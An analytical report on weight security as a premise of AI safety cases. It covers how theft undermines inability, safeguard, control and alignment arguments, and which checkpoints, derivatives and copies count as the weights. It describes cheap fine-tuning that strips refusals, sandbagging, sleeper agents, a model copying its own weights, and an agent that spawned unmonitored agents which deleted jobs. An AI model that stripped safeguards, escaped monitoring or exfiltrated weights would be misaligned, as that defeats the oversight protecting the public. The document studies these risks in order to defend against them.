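# Weight security as a premise of AI safety arguments that rely on controlled deployment

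## Closed models, safety cases and the role of the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, and these numbers are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which the model works through enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights hold everything the model has learned in training, including anything dangerous. The weights and the code to run them make up the trained model.

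Model weights are ordinary data, and anyone with the right access can copy them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most advanced AI models, describes the weights as in effect one computer file and treats having that file as equivalent to having trained the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) states that in some but not all cases, someone who acquires the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. That qualification is fair, since running a large model also requires suitable chips and software. Even so, a copy of the weights carries over most of what was gained from the money spent on development, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of US dollars for a leading system built from scratch.

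### How a hosted model reaches its users

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". In closed deployment, developers keep the weights and offer the model as a service, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. In an October 2023 blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled", and that it shared the weights with no one outside the company except its partner Microsoft.

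Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers, without access to the weights. The developer can therefore put checks on every request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical assistant. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban. A classifier, a separate model that sorts text, screens each request, then blocks and logs the harmful ones. If a request gets through, the assistant may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. Another classifier then checks the question and answer together and can block the answer. Users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts, first temporarily and then permanently, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Commercial services also commonly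 limit the number of requests per account, and the developer can switch the model off at any time.

Only the trained refusals among these safeguards are in the weights. The rest are separate software around the model, plus some staff. One further measure on Clymer and colleagues' list is partly in the weights. The developer collects newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) and retrains both the assistant and the classifiers on them every 24 hours, so the protection depends as much on this continuing work as on any one version of the weights. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers usually test and publicly release the system, but a thief would want the model.

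### What a safety case contains

A developer who wants to show that such a system is safe enough to release can write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The practice developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Assurance there used to mean following design rules, but after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Reviewers of a safety case presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

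The argument is structured as a tree, with the objective at the top. Buhl and colleagues give an example objective in which the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The developer breaks that top claim into sub-claims, each of which needs its own support, such as test results, expert judgement, mathematical models or records of company procedures. If the sub-claims are all true, the claim above them should follow.

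An assumption is a statement that the developer takes as true without arguing for it. Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the scope of a safety case, meaning the conditions under which it holds, and give the example of assuming that a safeguard resists jailbreaking. They say the scope should also record whether the developer will release the weights or offer the model only through an API, and which changes to that setting would call for an updated case.

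### One model, two kinds of claim

This report uses one hypothetical example from here on. A developer's pre-release tests show that its new model could help a person with basic laboratory training produce a known pathogen. The developer decides on closed deployment, with classifiers, monitoring and account checks around the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies had a similar concern in 2025 and added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

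*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes an inability safety case, which rests on what a model cannot do, from a control safety case, which rests on measures that stop people from misusing what it can do. If the biology tests had come out the other way, the developer could have argued from inability. The strongest form of that argument is a weights-level claim, meaning one that stays true whoever runs the model and however they modify it. A model that fails a biology test today might pass after further training, so the evidence for such a claim has to include serious attempts to train the model to pass. Even the inability case that Buhl and colleagues sketch holds only within a margin, which allows for one year of better prompting and supporting software, and for further training with over a tenth of the computing power that the first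 stage of training used. Once progress uses up that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case.

The developer cannot claim that the weights of the model in the example are safe in themselves, because the model has the dangerous ability. The developer has to argue that the classifiers, the monitoring and the bans keep the ability away from people who would misuse it. This argument is specific to the deployment and holds only under the stated conditions of use.

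The claim that "the model refuses dangerous biology questions" depends on the weights staying secure. It is easy to mistake for a weights-level claim because trained refusals are stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away with relatively few examples and keep the model's full capabilities.

Clymer and colleagues work a deployment-specific argument through to a number, and the arithmetic shows where the dependence lies. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

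R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the assistant on offer, minus R in a world without it.

Safeguards enter this calculation only as lost time. Say that an attacker needs r answers and could get Q of them per day from a version of the model that refused nothing. The work then takes r/Q days. Getting past the safeguards for those r requests costs a further E(r) days, a quantity that the developer estimates by paying skilled testers to try. If p₀ is the success curve for the unprotected model and p₁ the curve for the safeguarded service, then

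p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. To use invented figures, if a novice could reach some chance of success after 40 days with the unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes 160 days, the novice needs 200 days to reach the same chance. By then, on the developer's estimate of f, most novices will have given up. All of the protection comes from the 160-day delay, which measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards on the developer's own service. The formula has no term for someone who runs the model elsewhere.

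Around this calculation Clymer and colleagues build the safety case proper. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that pathway stays below the threshold.
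- The safeguards will in fact stay in place, or improve, for as long as the deployment lasts.

The second claim depends heavily on the developer's ability to react. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak, which works on any question, suddenly defeats the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer has committed to act within one month, in the extreme case by restricting access to the assistant, which it can do only for copies it holds.

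Custody of the weights belongs under the third claim, which has two short lines of evidence, neither of which mentions stolen weights. The first is the developer's procedural commitments. The second is a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards.

The argument for the hosted service is therefore conditional on custody of the weights. Safety cases often leave that condition in the background.

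The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a second instance. It specifies access through an API and an AI assistant that flags suspicious activity to staff, but the only assumptions it lists concern the margins for future capability gains. Both works illustrate a method, so one shouldn't read too much into what they omit. Clymer and colleagues' omission is also reasonable because a novice with less than $30,000 is unlikely to be able to steal weights from a leading AI company. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses similar reasoning in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It accepts that a leak of weights with this kind of biological capability "could be highly damaging", but considers the actors who would gain most from the model unlikely to pose much threat of theft. That seems right, but it doesn't cover a novice who gets a copy from a more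 capable thief.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with models that might secretly work against their developers, includes a section on the assumption that control measures are in use at all times. Control arguments depend on this assumption, and a major way for it to fail is for the weights to be stolen or become public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the same warning about every deployment safeguard. All twelve policies included such safeguards, and eleven included security for the weights. The developer Magic wrote that its safeguards are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". Amazon gave as a reason for its security measures that someone with unauthorised access to the weights could remove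 or bypass the guardrails.

### Theft and tampering

Security engineers distinguish the confidentiality of data, which fails when the wrong people obtain it, from its integrity, which fails when someone alters it without permission. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, lists both as objectives, along with availability, meaning that the owner can access the data when needed. California's Senate Bill 53 covers confidentiality and integrity by requiring large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" (quoted by METR).

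The two failures undermine the safety case in the biology example in different ways. An intruder might alter the weights so that a secret phrase makes the model answer anything. The developer would still have the only copy, but the evidence in the safety case would no longer be reliable because the developer tested a different model from the one it now serves. The intruder might instead copy the weights without changing them. The hosted service would then run as before and the test results would remain true of it, but they would not cover what other people could do with the stolen copy.

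Thiergart and colleagues choose a site's physical requirements based on whether its owner fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also fears sabotage.

The discussion from here on concerns confidentiality, which is also the subject of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind and Magic both draw on the report in their policies. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND produced the report, said that the work dealt specifically with keeping the weights from being stolen. Such theft is usually called exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights to a place that the developer does not control. The term covers both a foreign intelligence service that breaks in over a network and an employee who walks out with a drive.

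## What theft does to each kind of safety argument

A safety case can make one or more of four arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards stop people from misusing it, oversight of its actions would catch harm in time, or the model's own dispositions make it safe. After a theft, all four can still hold for the hosted service. Whether each holds for the stolen copy depends on how much it relies on properties of the weights, and on how much a thief can change those properties by further training.

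### The model lacks the ability

An inability argument doesn't depend on the developer's servers, so it is the most likely to hold after a theft. But its tests have to cover everything a thief can do to the model, which is more than a customer can do.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* lists sufficient elicitation among the main assumptions of inability arguments. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, and it is sufficient when test results come close to the most the model can do. The paper recommends good supporting software, repeated correction of the model's mistakes and, where possible, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples). A developer planning a closed deployment may see little reason to fine-tune in its tests if its customers can only send prompts. But a thief with the weights could fine-tune the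 model, so an inability claim that holds for customers' use could fail after a theft.

Fine-tuning also matters because a model might deliberately underperform on a test (known as sandbagging). The main remedy that *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes is to fine-tune the model on examples of the best possible behaviour. If the developer skips this step, a thief who trains the stolen model further might bring out an ability that the developer never saw.

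Theft also makes an inability case less reliable over time. When progress eliminates the safety margin, the developer can restrict its own service but not a stolen copy, which the thief can keep improving for as long as it is useful.

One way to build inability into the weights is to remove dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word.) The paper acknowledges that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. It suggests that good training data would be harder to get, and cites a cost of over $200,000 for making WMDP, a collection of datasets and tests on hazardous knowledge. That cost would deter an amateur, but it is small for a state or a well-funded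 criminal group, and a thief who already employs biologists might not need to pay it.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that the filtering produced the resistance. Different sets of weights can give the same outputs but respond differently to further training. The researchers reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance in an unfiltered model, using few resources, by changing its parameterization, which is how its weights encode what it computes. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a model whose weights contain no information about an excluded dataset can still have related knowledge that transfers to the subject, or be in a state from which it learns the subject quickly.

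This dispute is recent, and it's hard to say how it will be resolved for the largest models. For now, a developer who wants to argue that a thief couldn't get the ability from a stolen model would do better to try training it back in, on roughly the thief's budget, than to cite the filtering.

### Safeguards stop misuse

If the model has the ability, as in the biology example, theft immediately removes most of the support for the argument from safeguards, because the trained refusals are the only safeguard copied with the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, even offers the same weights as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with broader blocking classifiers on Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

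The refusals themselves are cheap to remove. An early demonstration used Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight models from Meta. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported undoing the safety training of models with up to 70 billion weights, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The largest model then refused about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and kept its general performance.

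The method in the title, low-rank adaptation, explains much of the low cost. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves a matrix W untouched and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is an n × n matrix, B is n × r, and A is r × n, then the correction has 2nr numbers to train, compared with n² in W. With n = 10,000 and r = 16, that is 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million, or about 0.3%.

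Since Llama 2, developers have tried to make safeguards that resist fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that attackers can still consistently undo state-of-the-art versions within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The same is true of unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model. This may be partly because researchers have trained each defence against only a narrow class of attacks. *Deep Ignorance* adds that it is hard to change a model's internal knowledge deeply enough to prevent recovery through training at the end of development. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and fine-tuning makes it accessible again.

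The effect on the risk estimate shows up in the formula from Clymer and colleagues. Their safeguards cost an attacker E(r) days of evasion for r requests. Someone with the weights pays a setup time s instead, which covers removing the refusals and getting the model to run. Writing p₂ for the success curve of a person with a stolen copy,

p₂(r/Q + s) = p₀(r/Q)

In the earlier invented example, evasion added 160 days to 40 days of work, for a total of 200. If setup replaces evasion and takes 10 days, also an invented figure, the total is 50. Evasion time also grows with the number of requests, and every attacker has to spend it, whereas one skilled person can do the setup once for everybody who later gets the modified copy.

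### Oversight would catch harm

In a control argument, a developer accepts that a model might try to cause harm but claims that people and software watching it would step in. This monitoring runs on the developer's systems, so it would not cover a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic samples its internal traffic with a monitor that checks 25% of the impactful actions Claude takes through common coding tools, and 0.2% of most other traffic in which the model uses tools. A further stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

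Keeping the weights secure is itself one of the controls. In an appendix on monitoring, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security first among its "blocking interventions", ahead of sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment), code review and blocking classifiers. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* also includes a model copying its own weights to servers it controls among the threats a safety case must address. In that scenario, the exfiltration is itself the failure of control, and it stops every other control from working.

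*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* splits the risk from a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(outcome | will scheme)

Control measures lower the last factor. With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, the product is 0.0001. If the chance of a bad outcome without controls is 0.5, theft raises the last factor from 0.01 to 0.5 and the product to 0.005, fifty times as much, even though the model is the same. The paper warns that numerical estimates of this kind would very likely be miscalibrated today, so the multiplication is useful mainly for showing which factor theft changes.

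A thief may well install some oversight, since thieves don't want a model to sabotage them either. But that oversight would protect only the thief's interests.

An incident at Anthropic gives some idea of what the developer could know about a stolen copy. According to ai.rud.is, an employee's agent, a model working through a task on its own, started more agents outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. With a stolen copy, the developer would have no record of anything the model did, and the damage would appear in other people's systems.

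### The model's dispositions make it safe

In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model would not choose to do harm even if it had the chance. Copying the weights does not change them, so a thief who runs the model unmodified gets the same dispositions that the developer tested. But retraining the model breaks the argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* explicitly assumes that nobody will modify the system, for instance by fine-tuning, in a way that makes it more likely to scheme. It cites earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model to act as a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

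Anthropic's risk report makes a claim of this type, that the specific training processes behind its models were somewhat unlikely to have produced unknown and pervasive misalignment. A thief's fine-tuning would not be one of those processes, so the claim does not cover a retrained copy.

How much theft weakens a safety case depends on which disposition the case relies on. A thief who wants help with a weapon has a strong reason to train away the model's unwillingness to help. The same thief has no obvious reason to give the model secret goals, so an argument that the model won't scheme might partly survive, provided the retraining has no side effects. It would survive fully only if retraining could not change the disposition at all. Fine-tuning has undone both refusals and unlearning, so there is little reason to expect that.

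### What a thief still needs

The discussion so far assumes that the thief can run and retrain the model at will, which takes hardware. The table uses the example of a model with one trillion weights. The memory it occupies depends on how precisely the computer stores each weight, and people who run large models often round the weights to save space, which somewhat reduces quality. The table assumes servers with eight accelerators, the chips that run AI models, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. It also assumes, for illustration, a rental price of $3 per accelerator-hour.

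| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Fewest accelerators | In whole servers | Assumed rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 32 | $96 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 16 | $48 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 8 | $24 |

The spare memory in the last server is useful because the model also needs room for the text it is processing. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different weights.

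On these assumptions, one heavily rounded copy costs about $17,000 a month to run around the clock. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but a modest criminal enterprise could. The $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example would cover at least a month. A thief with one project needs far less hardware than a company serving millions of customers.

Retraining a model takes more memory than running it. Fine-tuning every weight in the ordinary way takes around 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 gigabytes here, which fills 200 of these accelerators. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of that. Computing time is less of an obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* would take 1.8 × 10²¹ operations on a model of this size. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is 1,250 accelerator-hours,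 or $3,750 at the assumed price. Failed attempts and salaries would add to the cost, but removing refusals should take far fewer than 300 million tokens.

The thief also needs serving code, the software that loads the weights and produces answers. Free serving code exists for published model designs, but a closed model's design may be unpublished. The names and sizes of the matrices in the stolen files would reveal much of the design, and experienced engineers could probably work out much of the rest. It would be easier to steal the code along with the weights. Either way, the thief needs people who have run large models across several machines. A state or a rival AI company already employs such people, but a lone novice would have to find them.

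Finally, a hosted product includes tools outside the model, such as web search, code execution and the software that keeps an agent on task. A stolen model may perform worse at first without them, though a thief could substitute public versions.

A thief who has the weights can read model output that customers don't see. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic shows users summaries of its models' reasoning, and on Fable 5 also paraphrases much of the text that the model writes between actions. The purpose is to hinder distillation, the training of another model on Claude's outputs. The thief can record the original text, so a rival developer might want the weights even if it never served the stolen model to anyone.

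### Whether a stolen model is "effectively open"

People sometimes say that a stolen closed model is effectively an open one. For the person who holds it, that is nearly right, since the developer's controls are gone and the model can be retrained. For everyone else it depends on what the thief does next. Clymer and colleagues' formula can be extended to show this by adding up the risk over groups of possible attackers:

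R = Σᵢ aᵢ × Dᵢ × ∫ pᵢ(t) fᵢ(t) dt

Each group i has its own number of attempts, damage per success, chance of success and patience.

A public leak comes closest to open release. It raises the chance of success for every group that can find hardware or a willing host, and someone will probably publish a version without refusals. Reputable hosting companies may decline to serve stolen weights, though, which would make them harder for a novice to use than a properly licensed model. The developer and the authorities would also know about the leak, and independent researchers could study what the model can do.

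If the thief keeps the model private, the terms for novices don't change, and the argument for the hosted service may still be correct about them. But the sum gains a term for the thief, which could be large because an organisation able to steal the weights may also be able to do more damage with them. "Effectively open" is a poor description of this case because it wrongly suggests that the model has a great many users and that the public can see and test it.

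Sale falls between these cases, and its effect depends on what the thief sells. A thief who sells the files to a few rich buyers has some reason to keep them scarce, but each buyer can copy and resell them, and that risk is a reason for stronger security. A thief could instead run the model and sell access to it without safeguards, so buyers would need no accelerators, serving code or engineers of their own. It would then no longer be reassuring that novices are unlikely to steal weights, because they could buy access from someone who had stolen them.

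A stolen closed model could also be more dangerous than an open one of equal ability. Developers who plan to publish weights know that strangers will retrain the model, so they can filter the training data and test the model with that in mind. A developer relying on closed deployment has less reason to do so. The stolen model may also be more capable than any open model available at the time.

### A stolen key and a stolen copy

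In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorised access to its models without stealing any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and ai.rud.is both describe the incident, drawing on Anthropic's August risk report. The contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, the credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. That model was accessible for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content.

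Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Both accounts say that nobody took weights or reached customer data. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, had reported in April that members of a private online forum were using Mythos Preview. It quoted Anthropic as saying it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment. This may be the same incident, but neither account of the risk report mentions the forum.

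For those two weeks, the contractors had nearly the access a thief would have, because a very capable model answered them without its biological filters. But they could not retrain it, and their access ended when Anthropic closed the route. Anthropic could not have cut off access to a stolen copy, even if it had learned of the theft sooner.

Access through the developer's systems can also leave records. The Next Web describes a larger lapse disclosed in the same risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic still had the transcripts, though, and ran another Claude model over every message people sent in that period. The model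 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A developer whose weights had been copied would have no transcripts from the thief's machines to search.

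## Which files and copies count as the weights

A frontier developer usually has more than one copy of its model. Training produces a series of saved versions, engineers make smaller copies that need less compute to run, and safety teams make versions that refuse nothing. Other companies may also run copies on their own machines. Anyone making a safety case that depends on custody of "the weights" has to specify which of these files must stay in custody.

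### A test for what is in scope

In the invented biology example, the argument for the hosted service relied on the safeguards delaying every novice by 160 days. A stolen file defeats that argument if it gives the thief the ability after 10 days of setup, but not if it needs another year of work, because attacking the hosted service would then be faster.

The same reasoning works for money, staff and equipment. Let K(x) be what it would cost an attacker to regain the dangerous ability starting from an artifact x, and let K(public) be the cost of getting it from public sources alone, including open-weight models. Let B be the most that the safety argument assumes the attacker can spend. The artifact is in scope if

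K(x) ≤ B < K(public)

If K(public) is below B, the attacker could get the ability without the closed model, so securing that model adds no protection against them. If K(x) is above B, artifact x does not help the attacker enough to get the ability.

B differs between attackers, so a file can be in scope for a state and out of scope for a novice. But a skilled thief can do the expensive work once and pass on the result, so setting B by the novice's budget would be a mistake unless the developer has reason to think nobody will do this. The test also has to cover combinations of files, because two files that are each useless alone may be in scope together if one thief could take both.

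### One set of weights, two products

The final model is clearly in scope in the biology example, since a thief only has to remove the refusals and get the model running. But a developer who thinks in terms of products can easily misjudge which copies matter. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two products with the same weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their June launch describes them as two configurations of one model.

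Fable 5 went on general release with extra classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, requests for work that would accelerate frontier AI development, and attempts at distillation, which can be done without the weights. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to another model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic initially offered it only to vetted partners that defend critical software infrastructure.

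The argument that Fable 5 is safe for the general public relies on those classifiers. Anyone who copied the weights from a machine serving Fable 5 would not get the classifiers, and would in effect have Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons, although it judges the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons.

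The safety case for Mythos 5 also depends on the security of the Fable 5 copies. Anthropic can vet a small number of Mythos 5 partners carefully, but the machines that serve Fable 5 to the public hold the same weights and probably far outnumber those that serve the partners. A safety case for either product therefore has to cover every copy of the weights that serves either one.

Product test scores can also understate what a thief would gain. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers pass those requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing code that exploits software flaws. A developer who used product scores to decide how well to protect each file would give the Fable 5 copies too little protection.

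### Other versions of the model

Developers make versions of a model that don't refuse requests so they can find out what it is capable of. In one trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and one group could use Claude with its safeguards removed. A thief who took such a version would have no refusals to train away, so it is at least as valuable to them as the final model.

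Testing can create dangerous files even when the product is safe. As the previous section explained, a developer making an inability argument should try to train the ability into the model. If this works but costs more than the assumed attacker's budget, the argument may still hold for the product, but the developer now has a version of the model with the ability. That version is in scope, and the training data may be too, because a thief could use it to train the ability into an open-weight model.

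**The base model and earlier checkpoints.** A base model is the network after its first and largest stage of training, before the developer turns it into an assistant. A thief would have few refusals to remove, but the model follows instructions poorly and may lack abilities that come from later training. A checkpoint is a version saved during training. Anthropic saves these "snapshots" but, unless it notes otherwise, reports test results only for the final ones, so the results don't show what a thief could do with an earlier one.

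The cost of finishing the training is an upper limit on K for a checkpoint. If the whole run used $200 million of computing power (an invented figure), a thief with a checkpoint from halfway through would have about $100 million left to pay, and a thief with one from the 99% point would have $2 million. The thief may not need to finish, though, because the checkpoint could already have the dangerous ability. The developer can check by fine-tuning a few saved checkpoints and finding the earliest that passes the biology tests.

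Engineers often save the weight changes from low-rank adaptation as a separate file, called an adapter. An adapter for a closed model is useless to a thief who doesn't have that model. If the developer trained the adapter on an open-weight model, a thief can download that model, so the adapter alone may count as the weights.

A reduced-precision copy, with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, may be slightly worse in general but just as good at a dangerous task. It is also quicker to transfer. Such copies should count as the weights unless the developer has tested them on that task specifically and they have failed.

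**Smaller models trained from the large one** are in scope if they learned the dangerous ability or could regain it with little effort. Many will meet neither condition. Anthropic, for example, uses small models to classify and prevent misuse, and considers them much less capable than its main models. But a classifier can be in scope even without the dangerous ability. A thief would learn little biology from a stolen one, but could practise jailbreaks on it in private without losing any accounts, then use the successful ones on the hosted service. That would reduce E(r), the evasion time on which the argument relies.

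**Optimiser states.** The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and it usually keeps running averages of recent adjustments for each weight. The model doesn't use these averages to produce answers, so on their own they are of little use to a thief. But training software often stores a high-precision copy of the weights in the same files. For a model with one trillion weights, that copy takes up 4,000 gigabytes, twice as much as the 16-bit version. Developers should check what these files contain before treating them as harmless.

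A backup of the weights is as useful to a thief as the original. If the developer has encrypted it, K depends on how hard it is to get the key, so the key is in scope too.

According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives derivatives the same protection class as the model they come from. The classes are ASL-2, its baseline, and ASL-3, which adds enhanced security for the weights. Under this rule, Anthropic does not have to test every version, and the rule is cautious for small or heavily simplified derivatives.

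Giving a fine-tuned model the same protection as its parent is less cautious when the further training adds an ability that the parent lacked. Anthropic's inventory includes models that the company or its customers have fine-tuned. The most capable of these are based on Claude Haiku 4.5, an ASL-2 model, and Anthropic has not evaluated them. It describes their use as limited and their capabilities as presumably similar to the parent's. It also filters data in its fine-tuning products for harmful content. The presumption of similar capabilities seems fine for a customer-service assistant, but it would be much weaker for a version trained on virology, which would need its own test.

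### Copies in other hands

In February 2026, Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. A list of sales channels doesn't settle where the files are, because a cloud company can sell access to a model that runs on someone else's machines. If the provider's own machines run the model, they hold a copy, and the developer's custody depends partly on the provider's security. (Whether the provider itself could be an attacker is a matter for the next section.)

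Anthropic's models also run on government networks. The Claude Gov models, which have extra training for national security work and refuse some requests less often, run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks, and Anthropic does not currently monitor what they do. The most capable version is derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is an ASL-3 model under the derivative rule, but Anthropic is willing to serve Claude Gov without the classifiers that normally protect such models. The safety argument for these copies therefore has to rely on user vetting and network isolation.

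Outside evaluators who test through an API have only a key, which the developer can cancel. If an evaluator receives the files instead, that copy is in scope like any other. It may well be a version without refusals, since evaluators often need to test one. The developer should also find out whether the evaluator made working copies and what happened to them afterwards.

### How RAND, California and the EU define weights

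RAND (2024) defines weights as "the learnable parameters of AI models", including biases (learned numbers added to a unit's input). This covers every version above, even adapters and small models, but not the optimiser's running averages, encryption keys or dangerous training data. The report also leaves out the model's architecture and source code, though it acknowledges that they matter for security. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it and many staff need to know it. RAND also assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. An adapter or small model can meet RAND's definition but be smaller than that.

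California's Senate Bill 53 has a narrower definition. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model that changes during training and affects how the model turns inputs into outputs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a fine-tuned version of a frontier model counts. A smaller model trained from a frontier model has its own training run, which may fall below the threshold even if the model has the dangerous ability. A checkpoint could arguably fall below it too, since one saved 60% of the way through a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations has used only 0.9 × 10²⁶.

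The law's security provision applies to "unreleased" weights, a term missing from its list of definitions. The natural reading covers a closed model already on sale, because the developer has released access to the model but not the weights. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", but theft of weights counts as one in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it doesn't trigger the law's transparency report, although the evaluator's copy would be just as useful to a thief as the developer's.

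The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The European Commission describes it as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories agree to protect a model throughout its life, until its parameters are available for public download or securely deleted. This is the best of the three definitions for backups and retired models, because a copy stays covered after the developer stops using it. The code separately requires signatories to describe model versions, but only those on the market or in use, which leaves out a checkpoint that nobody has used since training.

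The code also exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public parameters. This resembles the K(public) part of the scope test, but the test is about one dangerous ability, while the exemption refers to capabilities in general. A specialised model could be worse than an open one at nearly everything and still be better at virology. The wording doesn't make clear whether such a model would be exempt, so a safety case should treat it as in scope.

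### Training methods and code

An attacker could steal the knowledge of how to make a model instead of the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), treats techniques and design know-how as a different kind of asset from weights. A developer can keep weights on a limited number of guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass one on.

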